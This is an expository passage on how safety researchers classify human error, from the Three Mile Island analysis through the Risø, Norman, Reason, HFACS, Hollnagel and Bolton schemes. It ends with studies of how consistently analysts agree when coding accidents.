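Every row of the table depends on when somebody closed the valves, which is unknown, and so does the remedy. Forgetful testers need a second person to check the valves after a test, while a hurried operator needs controls that are harder to confuse. An analyst who picked the likelier explanation and recorded only the left-hand column would hide this uncertainty from anyone who later searched the database.

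Whoever closed the valves, nobody noticed that they were closed for the first eight minutes of the accident. This failure of detection is a further malfunction, and there is more evidence about the working conditions behind it. Operators told the President's Commission, which investigated the accident in 1979, that a tag hanging on the instrument panel had obscured the indicator light for one of the valves. The Commission found that staff did not systematically check the plant's status and valve positions when shifts changed.

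If the testers did leave the valves closed, about five changes of shift passed before the accident. Even if a check at each change had only an even chance of revealing the closed valves, the chance that five independent checks would all miss them would be one in 32, or about 3 per cent. Not checking the valves at shift changes was a long-standing practice, so it counts as a condition rather than a cause, but it could still have been the easiest thing to change.

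The tag is harder to classify. If someone hung it that week, it was a change in working conditions and therefore a possible cause. But the President's Commission reported that tags on the panel marked out-of-service equipment and that many instruments were out of calibration. If the operators had long been used to working around such tags, this one was part of their normal working conditions. The tag also does not explain why they missed the light for the other valve.

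A shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit, so the imaginary room with 50 permanent alarms is close to the real one. An analyst who followed the definition would record those 52 alarms as a shaping factor and the many new alarms that sounded during the accident as a cause.

### The decision to cut back the cooling water

The operators judged how much water was in the reactor system mainly by the level in the pressuriser, a tank that holds a cushion of steam above the water to control the pressure. They had learned in training not to let the tank fill up, because without the steam they would lose control of the pressure. When the level rose, they inferred that the injection pumps were supplying too much water and cut back the flow. But the system was losing water through the relief valve at the top of the tank. As the pressure fell, steam formed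 elsewhere in the system and pushed water up into the pressuriser, so the gauge showed a high level while the reactor was running short of water.

| Facet | Likely entry | What another analyst might record |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Operation: supervisory control | Operation: manual control |
| External mode | Wrong act on the correct component | Omission of a task, if the task was to keep cooling the core |
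| Internal malfunction | Identification | Choice of goal |
| Mechanism | Familiar association short cut | Side effects or conditions not considered |
| Cause | Wrong information about the state of the plant | Inadequate knowledge or instructions, or an interfering task |
| Shaping factors | Conflicting goals, poor panel design, inadequate training | Time pressure, overlapping tasks |
| Situation factors | Unfamiliar task on demand, night shift, middle of shift | |

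The case for identification as the failed step, rather than the choice of goal, is strong. The crew protected the steam cushion instead of the core, but they believed the plant had too much water, and in that state protecting the cushion would have been a sensible way to keep the reactor safe. The question about identification also comes before the one about goals in the chart.

The mechanism is much less certain, because it depends on whether the crew realised that they had to reason the problem out. One operator's testimony to Congress about the search for a procedure suggests that they knew something was unusual but were looking for a rule, and that they went straight from seeing the rising level to the familiar response of reducing the flow. That would be a familiar association short cut. If they thought about where the water was going but overlooked the effect of steam, the mechanism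 was faulty reasoning. The plant's instruments recorded pressures and flows but not the crew's thoughts, and the operator testified after learning what had happened.

The indicator light for the relief valve is one of three defensible entries for the cause. According to the President's Commission, the light showed only the signal sent to the valve, so it could indicate a closed valve when the valve was open. The light's design was a permanent feature of the panel and therefore a shaping factor. It did no harm as long as the valve responded to the signal. When the valve stuck, the light gave the crew wrong information, which the March list counts as a cause. To explain the light's role, the analyst needs to enter it as both a shaping factor and a cause.

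The written procedures were also inadequate. According to the NRC's account of a study by the Essex Corporation, a consultancy, they did not help operators diagnose the failed relief valve or interpret a rising pressuriser level while the reactor pressure fell. They also gave no guidance on overriding the emergency injection after it had started automatically. An analyst could call this gap a general weakness in training and instruction, because it existed before the accident. But the stuck valve created a specific situation that required the missing guidance, and the list of causes includes such situations.

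An analyst who follows the June chart strictly may reach neither of these. Its first question is whether a plant fault interfered with the operator's task. Alarms were sounding and required action, so the answer could well be yes, and the cause would then be an interfering task. That entry is accurate, but it would fit almost any serious control-room emergency, and a designer can learn little from it.

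The plant's procedures required staff to close a backup valve if the pipe leading away from the relief valve became hotter than 130°F. The President's Commission found that staff had not done so before the night of the accident, although the temperature had been well above that limit. With the backup valve closed, a stuck relief valve could not have drained the system. Because staff had tolerated the high temperature, a hot pipe was also a less useful sign that the relief valve was open. The failure to close the backup valve should be recorded separately. If staff knew about the rule and chose not to follow it, the cause was an intentional act, for which the June chart has no branch.

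The night shift is easy to record on the form, but it does not show that the crew were tired or that tiredness affected their decision. Hobbs and Williamson found an early-morning peak in skill-based errors, but this crew misdiagnosed the state of the plant, so the finding gives little support for attributing their error to the time of day.

### Remedies and the verdict of "operator error"

Rasmussen and colleagues listed eight kinds of action for improving human performance, from reinforcing instructions and retraining staff to changing the equipment, work planning and the organisation. Each entry in the record of the cooling decision suggests a different action.

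| Entry in the record | Possible remedy |
|---|---|
| Wrong act on the injection pumps | A rule, or an automatic lock, that keeps the pumps running until certain conditions are met |
| Misidentified state of the plant | A display of how close the cooling water is to boiling |
| Short cut from a high level to "too much water" | Simulator exercises in which the level and the pressure point to different conclusions |
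| Wrong information about the relief valve | A sensor that detects the valve's actual position |
| Inadequate instructions | A procedure for a rising level with falling pressure |
| Conflicting goals | A clear rule that cooling the core comes before protecting the steam cushion |
| Unfamiliar task on demand | An engineer on call to help with diagnosis while the crew works the controls |

The facets do not show which remedy would prevent the most accidents, or whether any one remedy would have been enough at Three Mile Island. A valve sensor would have revealed the stuck relief valve but not a leak from a broken pipe. The boiling display would have helped with both. To choose between them, a designer needs to know what other faults could mislead a crew in the same way, and cannot learn that from the record of a single accident.

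The operators made a serious error. They had a reading of the falling pressure, and the damage would have been far smaller if they had left the injection pumps alone. An investigator who stopped at "operator error" would naturally recommend retraining the crew or telling them to follow their instructions, but they had no adequate instructions on the crucial point. The NRC's inquiry commissioned the Essex study to find out how far the control room design, training and emergency procedures had caused the operators' errors.

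There was also evidence that the problem extended beyond one crew. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency injection as the pressuriser level rose. The fuel suffered no damage because the reactor was running at low power and the crew found the open valve in about 20 minutes. Nobody passed a clear warning on to the operators at Three Mile Island. If only the 1979 crew had been retrained, operators at other plants of that design could still have made the same mistake.

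## Later classifications of slips, mistakes, violations and latent failures

Psychologists in the United States and Britain divided errors mainly by whether people did what they intended. The Three Mile Island operators meant to cut back the cooling water, while Taylor and Rasmussen's operator, who switched off the wrong pumps while on the telephone, probably did so unintentionally. The Risø scheme has no separate heading for this difference, although an analyst can often work it out from the mental step that failed.

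### Norman's slips and mistakes

Donald Norman studied human error at the University of California, San Diego, at the same time as the Risø group. In *Errors in Human Performance* (1980), Norman defined a *mistake* as an error in forming an intention and a *slip* as an error in carrying one out. For example, a driver makes a mistake by deciding to take the motorway without knowing that it is closed, and a slip by deciding to avoid the motorway but turning onto it out of habit.

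The steps of the Risø chart fit roughly into two classes, mistakes and slips. A failure of detection, identification or choice leaves the person with a wrong intention or none, so it leads to a mistake. A failure of execution is a slip. A failure of procedure can be either, because a person may plan the actions badly, which is a mistake, or plan them well and skip one, which is a slip.

Norman's division is much coarser than Rasmussen's, but it bears directly on remedies. Someone who makes a slip already knows what to do, so further instruction is unlikely to help. Norman suspected that slips even become more likely as people gain skill. He expected that when a trained person lacks information about the situation, perhaps because of a badly designed display, the result would almost always be a mistake.

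Slips and mistakes also differ in how easily people notice them. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, argued that to detect a slip, a person must compare what happened with what they intended. By the same reasoning, a mistake is harder to notice because the action at first matches the intention, as it did when the Three Mile Island crew meant to reduce the inflow of water and succeeded.

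For the 1981 article, Norman examined about 1,000 slips, 200 of them from his own collection. He explained them using *schemas*, organised units of memory that can control actions. An intention such as driving home activates many smaller schemas, for braking, turning and so on. Each takes effect when it is active enough and the situation matches its trigger closely enough. Norman's route to the fish shop was almost the same as his route home, so he needed an extra schema for the one different turn. If that schema was not active enough when he reached the turn, he arrived home without fish.

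He grouped slips by the stage at which they arise.

| Stage | What goes wrong | Example from Norman's collection |
|---|---|---|
| Forming the intention | The person specifies the act too vaguely (a *description error*) | Putting the lid of the sugar bowl on a coffee cup |
| Activating schemas | A familiar habit takes over (a *capture error*) | Counting copied pages "8, 9, 10, Jack, Queen, King" after playing cards |
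| Triggering schemas | An active schema takes effect at the wrong moment | A runner who is counting steps answers "Good morning" with "Thirty-three" |

A capture error is close to what Rasmussen and colleagues called a stereotype take-over. Norman explained more fully than they did why one habit rather than another takes over, but accepted that many of his examples fit more than one category.

The first row of the table conflicts with his earlier definition. In 1980, he classed any error up to and including the formation of the intention as a mistake. In 1981, he counted description errors as slips, along with *mode errors*, in which a person misjudges what state a device is in. In one experimental text editor, a user who typed "edit" while the program was in command mode destroyed the whole document and the means of recovering it. The user had misjudged the situation, which is a mistake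 by the 1980 definition and a failure of identification on the Risø chart. Anyone comparing counts of slips needs to know which definition the analysts used.

Classifying errors by one person's intention also works badly for teams. Norman described an engine fire in which the co-pilot turned off the alarm and the pilot shut down the engine. Neither pulled the fire extinguisher handle, because each thought the other had. The problem was that the pilots had not settled who would do what, and an analyst who recorded two individual mistakes would leave that out. Norman discussed such cases separately, as errors of social interaction.

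### Reason's three error types

In 1990, James Reason combined Norman's distinction with Rasmussen's three levels in his Generic Error-Modelling System. He put slips at the skill-based level, together with *lapses*, which are failures of memory, and divided mistakes into rule-based and knowledge-based ones. His later book chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* illustrates the types with errors in prescribing and giving medicines.

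| Type | What goes wrong | Reason's example |
|---|---|---|
| Skill-based slip | The action does not go as planned | A physician writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 |
| Skill-based lapse | The person forgets something | A nurse gives a dose late |
| Rule-based mistake | The person applies the wrong rule, or fails to apply the right one | A physician uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney problems |
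| Knowledge-based mistake | The person has no suitable rule and reasons wrongly or from incomplete knowledge | A junior doctor does not realise that kidney patients need a different dose |

Norman would have called the last two errors mistakes. Separating them is useful because the physician needs a better way to select the formula, while the junior doctor first needs to learn that an adjustment is necessary.

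Reason described three kinds of rule-based mistake. A person may apply a good rule where it does not fit, as when a doctor in a flu epidemic assumes that a feverish child has flu and misses meningitis. A person may also have learned a bad rule, as when a technician rewiring a signal box before the Clapham rail disaster habitually bent old wires back instead of removing them. A person may also fail to apply a good rule, such as a standard procedure.

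Reason's types differ from Rasmussen's mechanisms in how they treat a person who works at the wrong level. In 1965, a power station operator recalibrated the frequency meter when he should have disconnected load. In Rasmussen's scheme this is a familiar association short cut, which means that the operator followed a rule when the situation called for reasoning. In Reason's it would be a rule-based mistake, which identifies only the level at which the operator was working. Reason did write of a "reluctant rationality" that makes people prefer automatic responses even when a problem demands thought. But he listed it as a bias that affects both kinds of mistake, so an error's category does not show whether the bias played a part.

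Nearly all the types follow from one principle, which Reason called under-specification. When attention, memory or information is incomplete, the mind falls back on a response that is frequent and familiar in that setting. Reason reported that about 40 per cent of absent-minded slips are intrusions of a strong habit. In 1982, a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker. A low railway bridge sheared off the top deck, killing six people. The driver told the inquest that he had not been thinking of the vehicle as a double-decker.

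Researchers can test the principle's prediction that people will substitute common actions for rare ones more often than the reverse. The principle is less useful for predicting when an error will happen, since the bus driver must often have driven double-deckers without hitting a bridge.

### Why Reason set violations apart

In his early research, Reason used diaries and questionnaires to study everyday absent-mindedness. In *From little slips to big disasters* (2017), he recalled that his view changed in the mid-1980s, largely because of analyses of the Chernobyl disaster. He concluded that a theory of unintended errors also needed a separate category for intentional deviations, or *violations*.

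At Chernobyl in 1986, the operators of a nuclear reactor were carrying out an electrical test. According to Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, the test plan required them to switch off the emergency core cooling system. The reactor then became increasingly unstable, and they improvised by disabling its remaining defences. They did this deliberately, for goals that seemed sensible or necessary at the time. A theory of attention and memory cannot explain such decisions, because they also depend on people's goals, how dangerous they think an act is and what their superiors expect.

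A violation differs from sabotage because the person usually intends to break the rule but not to cause harm. A violation can also be a mistake. For example, an operator may knowingly switch off a safety system because they falsely believe the reactor is stable. An analyst then has to record both that the operator broke the rule on purpose and that the plan was wrong. Reason wrote that failing to comply with a standard procedure can be both an error and a violation.

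The Risø form included intentional acts as only one entry in its list of causes. Reason's category of violations makes deliberate rule-breaking much easier to find in records, but classifying an act as a violation requires evidence of what the person knew. At Three Mile Island, staff left the backup valve open although the pipe was hotter than the procedures allowed. This was a violation if they remembered the limit and ignored it, but a lapse if they had forgotten it.

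### Active failures and latent conditions

In the same article, Reason divided human contributions to accidents by when they take effect. An *active failure* is an error or violation with an immediate harmful effect, usually by someone at the front line, such as a pilot or control room operator. A *latent failure* is an earlier decision or action whose harmful effects stay hidden until they combine with a local trigger. Designers, managers, regulators and maintenance staff are most likely to create one. Reason later preferred the term *latent condition*, which also covers weaknesses that result from reasonable decisions.

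He gave the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized. Leaving the doors open was an active failure. The latent failures behind it were that the crew was overworked and too small, and that managers were pressing them to keep to a tight schedule.

Reason compared latent failures to germs that live in the body and cause disease only in combination with something else. The more latent failures a plant has, the more likely some are to combine with the right trigger. The number of possible combinations also grows faster than the number of latent failures. Going from 10 latent failures to 20, for example, increases the number of possible pairs about fourfold, from 45 to 190, although most pairs will be harmless.

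The idea came partly from Risø, and Reason cited Rasmussen and Pedersen when he introduced the distinction. He added a general account of how senior managers' decisions lead, through departments such as training and maintenance, to conditions in which front-line staff make errors. For example, poor training can lead to ignorance of the system, overwork or failure to notice hazards, each of which can cause many different unsafe acts. He therefore thought that safety staff would achieve more by improving training than by trying to prevent each act separately.

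As evidence, Reason cited an analysis by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, which found 387 root causes in 180 event reports from 1983 and 1984. The analysis classed 52 per cent of the causes as human performance problems, 33 per cent as design deficiencies and 7 per cent as manufacturing deficiencies. Reason concluded that people had created at least 92 per cent of the causes, but that operators had initiated only about 8 per cent.

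He did not explain the second figure, but it matches the share of causes in which staff failed to follow procedures. These made up 16 per cent of the human performance problems:

0.52 × 0.16 = 0.083, or about 8 per cent.

If that is how he reached it, he attributed all gaps in knowledge or training to the organisation. These gaps made up another 18 per cent of the human performance problems. An analyst who attributed them to operators instead would put the operators' total share at about 18 per cent of all causes. The figures support the claim that most causes lie away from the front line, but the share depends on where the analyst stops tracing causes.

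Reason conceded that his comparison of latent failures to germs was not yet a workable theory. He wrote that it would have little value if investigators could identify latent failures only after an accident. Every plant has decisions that would look like latent failures if something went wrong, so safety staff need signs of trouble they can measure beforehand.

### HFACS

People often call Reason's account the Swiss cheese model. Each layer of a system is a slice, its weaknesses are holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, admired the model but criticized it for not defining the holes. They developed a list of these weaknesses from more than 300 US naval aviation accidents and refined it with records from other military and civilian bodies. The resulting system, HFACS, has 17 categories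 on four levels.

| Level | Categories | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Skill-based, decision and perceptual errors; routine and exceptional violations | A pilot omits an item on a checklist |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Adverse mental states, adverse physiological states, physical or mental limitations, poor crew coordination, poor personal readiness | The pilot is mentally tired |
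| Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision, inappropriate planned operations, failure to correct a known problem, supervisory violations | A supervisor pairs two inexperienced pilots for a night flight in bad weather |
| Organisational influences | Resource management, organisational climate, operational process | The organisation cuts flight training to save money |

An investigator can record findings at every level for one accident. In 1972, an airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades while its crew were trying to find out why an indicator light had failed. The autopilot had stopped holding altitude, and nobody was watching the instruments. In HFACS, the unnoticed descent is a skill-based error, and the failure to assign someone to fly the aircraft is poor crew coordination. Norman had discussed the same crash as a problem of social interaction, which his categories of slips and mistakes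 did not cover.

Shappell and Wiegmann cited Rasmussen's 1982 article among the sources for their error types, but they dropped two of his distinctions. Their "decision errors" include both rule-based and knowledge-based mistakes, so results reported at this level do not show whether pilots chose the wrong procedure or had no procedure to choose. They also grouped distraction and mental fatigue under adverse mental states, whereas the Risø scheme separated causes from general conditions.

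HFACS gives more guidance on violations. A *routine* violation is habitual, and those in charge tolerate it. Shappell and Wiegmann's example is a driver who always does 64 miles an hour in a 55 zone, knowing that the police rarely stop anyone at that speed. An investigator who finds a routine violation must also look for the people who failed to enforce the rule. An *exceptional* violation, such as driving at 105 in the same zone, is an isolated act, untypical of the person, that management does not condone. Shappell and Wiegmann called most exceptional violations "appalling", a kind of judgement that Rasmussen tried to keep out of the description of an event.

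The upper levels prompt investigators to ask questions they might otherwise miss, but may also lead them to fill in a category without enough evidence. In 1982, an airliner crashed into the Potomac River near Washington after its captain repeatedly dismissed the first officer's warnings about the engine instruments. Shappell and Wiegmann suggested that the pairing of these two pilots might have been equally responsible, although the accident report had not specifically addressed it. Their suggestion was a good reason to examine how the airline paired its crews, but was not enough by itself to fault the people who drew up the schedule.

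### Hollnagel's phenotypes and genotypes

Erik Hollnagel, who had worked on the Risø question charts, objected to classifications that mix what an observer can see with what an analyst infers. He borrowed two terms from genetics. An error's *phenotype* is its observable form, such as a missing step, and its *genotype* is its inferred origin, such as inattention.

If a plant sorts its errors into omissions, steps in the wrong order, inattention and poor training, a step that a technician forgets through inattention belongs in two classes. If one analyst chooses "omission" and another chooses "inattention", their totals will differ even though they agree about what happened. The list also doesn't show that the omission is on record while the inattention may be a guess.

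The 1981 scheme already avoided this problem by recording the external mode separately from the mechanism. Hollnagel went further in 1993 by defining phenotypes strictly as departures from a planned sequence of actions, such as A, then B, then C, then D.

| What the person does | Phenotype |
|---|---|
| A, C, D | Omission |
| A, B, B, C, D | Repetition |
| A, B, X, C, D | Intrusion |
| A, C, B, D | Reversal, a compound of simpler phenotypes |

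Other phenotypes cover actions that start or finish too early or too late. Because the definitions refer only to the plan and the actions, a computer can apply them while somebody works. But they require a complete plan, which rarely exists for an unfamiliar emergency, and they don't explain why the error happened.

In 1998, Hollnagel combined groups of phenotypes and genotypes in a method called CREAM. *Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM)*, a description of the technique, explains that these groups let an analyst define links between the causes and consequences of an error. To investigate an event, the analyst starts from the error's observable form and works backwards. For example, an action on the wrong object might follow from a wrong identification, which might follow from a poor label. The same links can help to predict errors in a future task.

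The genotypes in CREAM include features of the equipment and the organisation as well as of the person. An analyst can therefore trace a technician's action to a management decision within one analysis, but would need a separate record for the manager's error under the Risø scheme. This flexibility also means that analysts who follow different links will trace the same act to different origins.

CREAM also replaces Rasmussen's three levels with four modes of control, called scrambled, opportunistic, tactical and strategic. These describe how much control people have over their choice of actions, and Hollnagel expected performance to become more reliable as control increased. An operator with no time to plan has little control even in a familiar situation, which the three levels do not capture well. Hollnagel later questioned using human error as an explanation at all. *State of science evolving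 perspectives on human error* reviews the wider change of outlook that this was part of.

### Bolton's link between form and origin

Bolton (2017), in *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior*, objected that using phenotypes and genotypes side by side does not explain how they are connected. He tried to derive both from a formal model that breaks a task into activities and single actions, each of which is ready, in progress or done. Logical conditions specify when a person should start, repeat or finish each one. An error is a change of state that breaks one of these conditions, and the broken condition shows what information the person failed to take into account.

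Bolton's main example is a coffee machine. After the machine fills the cup, the user should take the cup, remove the used coffee pod and switch off the power. The goal is to have the coffee, but whether it is right to stop also depends on the other parts of the activity.

| Has the user done all the parts? | Has the user reached the goal? | If the user stops now |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Correct |
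| No | Yes | Post-completion omission |
| Yes | No | Non-completion omission |
| No | No | Spurious termination omission |

Bolton defines a post-completion omission as forgetting a step that comes after the goal has been reached. For example, a user takes the coffee but leaves the pod in the machine, or a technician gets the result of a safety test but forgets to reopen the test valves. Rasmussen and colleagues classified this as forgetting an isolated act. Bolton's definition is more precise, because an analyst can use it to look for such steps before anyone forgets them.

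Bolton showed that his system could represent each of Hollnagel's phenotypes and Reason's types of slip. This is good evidence of coverage, but does not show that the explanations are correct. The model may show that the technician overlooked the open steps, but not whether the reason was a telephone call, tiredness or a badly written checklist. Bolton also left out most rule-based and all knowledge-based mistakes, because his method assumes that people know how to do the task. It could not explain why the Three Mile Island crew misjudged the amount of water in the reactor.

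His full list has about 50 types of error, and the analyst assigns each one to a particular activity or action. That level of detail suits a computer simulation better than a plant's annual statistics, where most of the types would have few or no cases.

### One wrong pump in seven classifications

Suppose a technician has an order to isolate cooling pump A by closing its valves, so that a crew can repair it. An identical pump, B, stands beside it, and the labels on both have faded. A colleague interrupts, and the technician, who still means to isolate pump A, closes the valves on pump B. The supervisor knew the labels had faded, but the plant had put off replacing them to save money.

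| Classification | Likely entry | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen and colleagues | Act on the wrong component; failure of execution; topographic misorientation; distraction by another person; badly designed workplace | The decision about the labels, unless the analyst opens a separate record |
| Norman | Slip, of the type called a description error | The interruption, the labels and the decision to keep them |
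| Reason | Skill-based slip as the active failure; poor labels as a latent condition | The exact form of the act |
| HFACS | Skill-based error; adverse mental state; failure to correct a known problem; resource management | The exact form of the act, since a forgotten step would have the same entries |
| Hollnagel's phenotypes | Omission of pump A and intrusion of pump B | Any explanation |
| CREAM | Action on the wrong object, with links to the distraction and the labels | Which of the links mattered most |
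| Bolton | Substitution of one pump for the other, or an omission and an intrusion | The distraction and the state of the labels |

Bolton's method can classify isolating the wrong pump in two ways, depending on how the analyst models the job. If the model has a single "isolate" action and the technician supplies the pump as a value, the technician has supplied the wrong value. If isolating each pump is a separate action, the technician has left out one action and added another. The definitions are exact, but analysts need to agree on the model before their results will match.

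A designer who wants to prevent the slip would learn most from the Risø entry, which separates the reach for the wrong pump from the interruption that caused it. A plant manager may get more from HFACS, because two of its four entries concern decisions made above the technician's level. The phenotypes would be most useful to an engineer writing software that raises an alarm when someone closes a valve and the plan doesn't call for it.

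Bolton wrote in 2017 that Reason's types and Hollnagel's phenotypes were the most widely used general taxonomies. HFACS was still current in aviation in March 2024, when SKYbrary, an online safety reference, last revised its article *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (2024). That revision is only weak evidence of how many investigators used the scheme in 2025 and 2026.

The classifications differ more if the error began with someone other than the technician. Suppose a planner accidentally typed "pump B" on the work order, and the technician followed it. For Norman, the planner made a slip, and the technician made a mistake because the order led to a wrong intention. On the Risø form, the external mode is the same as before, but the cause is now incorrect instructions. An analyst looking for phenotypes finds no error by the technician if the written order serves as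 the plan, but finds the same omission and intrusion as before if the plan is what the repair required.

Now suppose the order was correct, but a plant rule required the technician to read the label aloud to a second person before closing any valve. Nobody in the crew had followed this rule for years. In HFACS, the investigator would add a routine violation to the slip and ask why supervisors had tolerated it. The violation removed a chance to catch the error before the valves closed, though it did not make the technician reach for the wrong pump. Retraining only this technician would not stop the rest of the crew from skipping the check.

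## How consistently analysts classify errors, and how error rates are estimated

Rasmussen and colleagues wanted event records that plants could compare and counts that risk analysts could use to estimate error rates. Both uses depend on different analysts giving the same label to the same event. Otherwise, a difference between two plants' totals may reflect only differences in how their analysts labeled events.

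### Percentage agreement and kappa

The simplest measure of consistency is percentage agreement. If two analysts classify 100 event reports and give the same label to 70 of them, they agree on 70 per cent. But two people who chose labels at random would also agree on some reports, and they would do so more often with fewer categories. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a coefficient, kappa, that removes this chance agreement:

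kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose the two analysts would have agreed on 40 of the 100 reports by chance. Then

kappa = (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.5.

The analysts agreed on 30 of the 60 reports on which they could have agreed beyond chance, which gives a kappa of 0.5. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and any threshold in between is a convention. Isaac, Lyons and colleagues (2003) treated values of 0.40 or less as poor and 0.75 or more as excellent in *Validation of the Human Error in ATM (HERA-JANUS) Technique*.

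Percentage agreement is most misleading for rare categories. Suppose two analysts each find a violation in five of the same 100 reports, but have only one of those reports in common. They agree on 92 reports, the one that both marked and the 91 that neither did. If each had marked five per cent of the reports at random, they would have agreed on about 90.5 per cent, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.16.

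Even that figure depends on how chance agreement is defined. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* also describes a definition in which each rater tosses a fair coin, which makes chance agreement 50 per cent and gives the same two analysts a score of 0.84. The lower value is the better guide here, because the analysts' lists of violations are almost entirely different. Comparing totals would have missed this, since each analyst recorded five violations. Ross, Wallace and Davies (2004), in *Measurement issues in taxonomic reliability*, discussed similar difficulties with correlations, agreement indices and corrections for chance.

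### Sorting causes that somebody else has found

Early tests of HFACS, the four-level system from naval aviation, typically used three or four coders. Ergai (2013), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, used 125 safety professionals from several industries, all trained in HFACS. They sorted 95 short statements of causes from real accident reports into the 19 categories of a later version of the system.

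The coders agreed on the level of the system 85 per cent of the time (kappa 0.79) and on the category 69 per cent of the time (kappa 0.67). Kappa fell less than the percentage because chance agreement is roughly 27 per cent with these four levels and only 5 per cent with 19 categories.

Agreement varied widely around these averages, depending on the statement. For the statement that workers on one shift had failed to tell the next shift about a hazard, 99 per cent of the coders chose the category for communication. For the statement that a ship's captain did not hold a licence, the coders used 11 categories, and only 22 per cent chose the most common one. A captain is both an operator and a supervisor, and somebody in the company had also hired him, so coders could reasonably choose any of several categories.

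Three of the five categories that fell below Ergai's minimum for reliability concerned supervision. The other two were skill-based error (kappa 0.56) and decision error (0.46). One statement described an experienced worker who forgot to purge a tank and test it for vapours before cutting. Eighty-one per cent of the coders called this a skill-based error and 18 per cent a decision error. The distinction between these two categories is the one closest to Rasmussen's levels of behaviour, on which Haar's three raters had also failed to agree.

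Confusion between two categories also distorts trends. Suppose a plant has 100 skill-based errors and 100 decision errors a year, and coders put a fifth of each kind in the other category. The recorded totals are still 100 and 100. A new training course then halves the decision errors to 50. The coders record 40 of these correctly and add 20 skill-based errors, so recorded decision errors fall to 60, a drop of 40 per cent instead of 50. Recorded skill-based errors also fall, from 100 to 90, although the true number is still 100.

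Ergai repeated the exercise two weeks later with 59 coders and got almost the same kappa, 0.66, so the disagreement was stable and unlikely to come from temporary carelessness. Ergai attributed much of it to training. Some coders, for example, classified the effects of an act instead of the act itself. A construction worker who smoked marijuana on the job had committed a violation, but nearly a third of the coders chose a category for his mental or physical state.

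Ergai called the weak categories in these data a "cause for considerable concern". *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, the journal version by Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016), concluded that the framework was reliable but that training could be improved. Shappell and Wiegmann, who developed HFACS, co-wrote both this article and *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, 2015), a review that found acceptable reliability in most of 14 published papers. The detailed figures support a narrower conclusion than either article draws. Trained coders are fairly consistent in assigning a stated cause to a level of an organisation, but much less consistent in judging whether an operator's error was one of skill or of decision.

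### Coding whole incidents

Ergai's coders received each cause already written as a sentence, whereas an investigator has to find the causes first. O'Connor and Walker (2011) came closer to a real investigation in *Evaluation of a Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*. They divided 204 military students of aviation safety into 30 groups, gave each group the evidence from one of two real mishaps, and had the groups code the causes with the US Department of Defense's version of HFACS.

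The groups agreed well about what had not contributed. Mean agreement between groups was at least 50 per cent for 91 per cent of the codes they left unselected, but for only 14.6 per cent of the codes they selected. This difference is largely due to the number of codes available. The Department's version has 147 fine codes (O'Connor, 2008, *HFACS with an additional level of granularity*). Two groups that each picked ten codes at random would agree on the status of about 87 per cent of the codes, while sharing on average fewer than one of their ten choices. The participants were students, so experienced investigators might do better, but working in teams did not produce good agreement on the selected codes.

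*Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (2011) compared military air traffic controllers with human factors specialists. Both groups learned HFACS from a workbook and coded the findings of 14 incident reports, and consensus was similarly low in both. A pilot study in *An attribute agreement analysis method for HFACS inter-rater reliability assessment* (Cotter and Yesilbas, 2018) found that coders repeated their own earlier answers 79 to 93 per cent of the time but agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time. Each coder apparently interpreted the categories consistently, but differently from the others.

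None of these studies tested the mechanisms in the Risø scheme. The nearest equivalent is a study of HERA-JANUS, a European air traffic control scheme with more than 350 categories. Like the Risø form, it has separate headings for the type of error, its mechanism and the surrounding conditions. Isaac and colleagues asked incident investigators, human factors specialists and air traffic experts to classify errors in real incident reports. The original investigators had already identified the errors, so everyone classified the same acts.

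In *Developing a contributing factor classification scheme for Rasmussen's AcciMap*, Goode, Salmon and colleagues (2017) tested a scheme for AcciMap, a later method of Rasmussen's that diagrams the causes of an accident by level, from equipment up to government. Eleven people who worked in led outdoor activities coded factors from four incident reports on two occasions.

| Study | Agreement at a broad level | Agreement at a finer level |
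|---|---|---|
| Ergai | 85% on 4 levels | 69% on 19 categories |
| Goode and colleagues | 69% and 74% on 14 codes | 59% and 64% on 107 codes |
| Isaac and colleagues | 78% on the general type of error | 59% on the specific type, 42% on the mechanism |

The last row makes the air traffic scheme look more consistent than it is, because Isaac and colleagues measured agreement differently. They took the share of participants who chose the most popular answer. Suppose four of ten analysts choose "habit" and the other six split evenly among three other mechanisms. Agreement is 40 per cent by this measure, but only nine of the 45 possible pairs of analysts agree, which is 20 per cent.

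The kappas for the air traffic scheme ranged from 0.13 to 0.30, all poor by the scale in the same document. Isaac and colleagues nevertheless reported a high degree of agreement, partly because every kappa was statistically significant. A significance test can show that analysts agreed more often than they would by chance, but with enough codings even a very small improvement over chance is significant. A safety manager needs the size of kappa to judge whether two investigators would record the same mechanism. The participants' own impressions were also a poor guide, since 75 per cent of them were confident in their classifications despite the low kappas.

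Rasmussen and colleagues had reserved the task of classifying the mechanism for specialists. However, human factors specialists reached 50 per cent agreement among themselves on the mechanism, and incident investigators 51 per cent, so expertise in psychology gave no visible advantage. Isaac and colleagues suggested that incident reports often lack the detail needed to judge a mental process. If so, interviewing the people involved would improve the coding more than using better-qualified coders.

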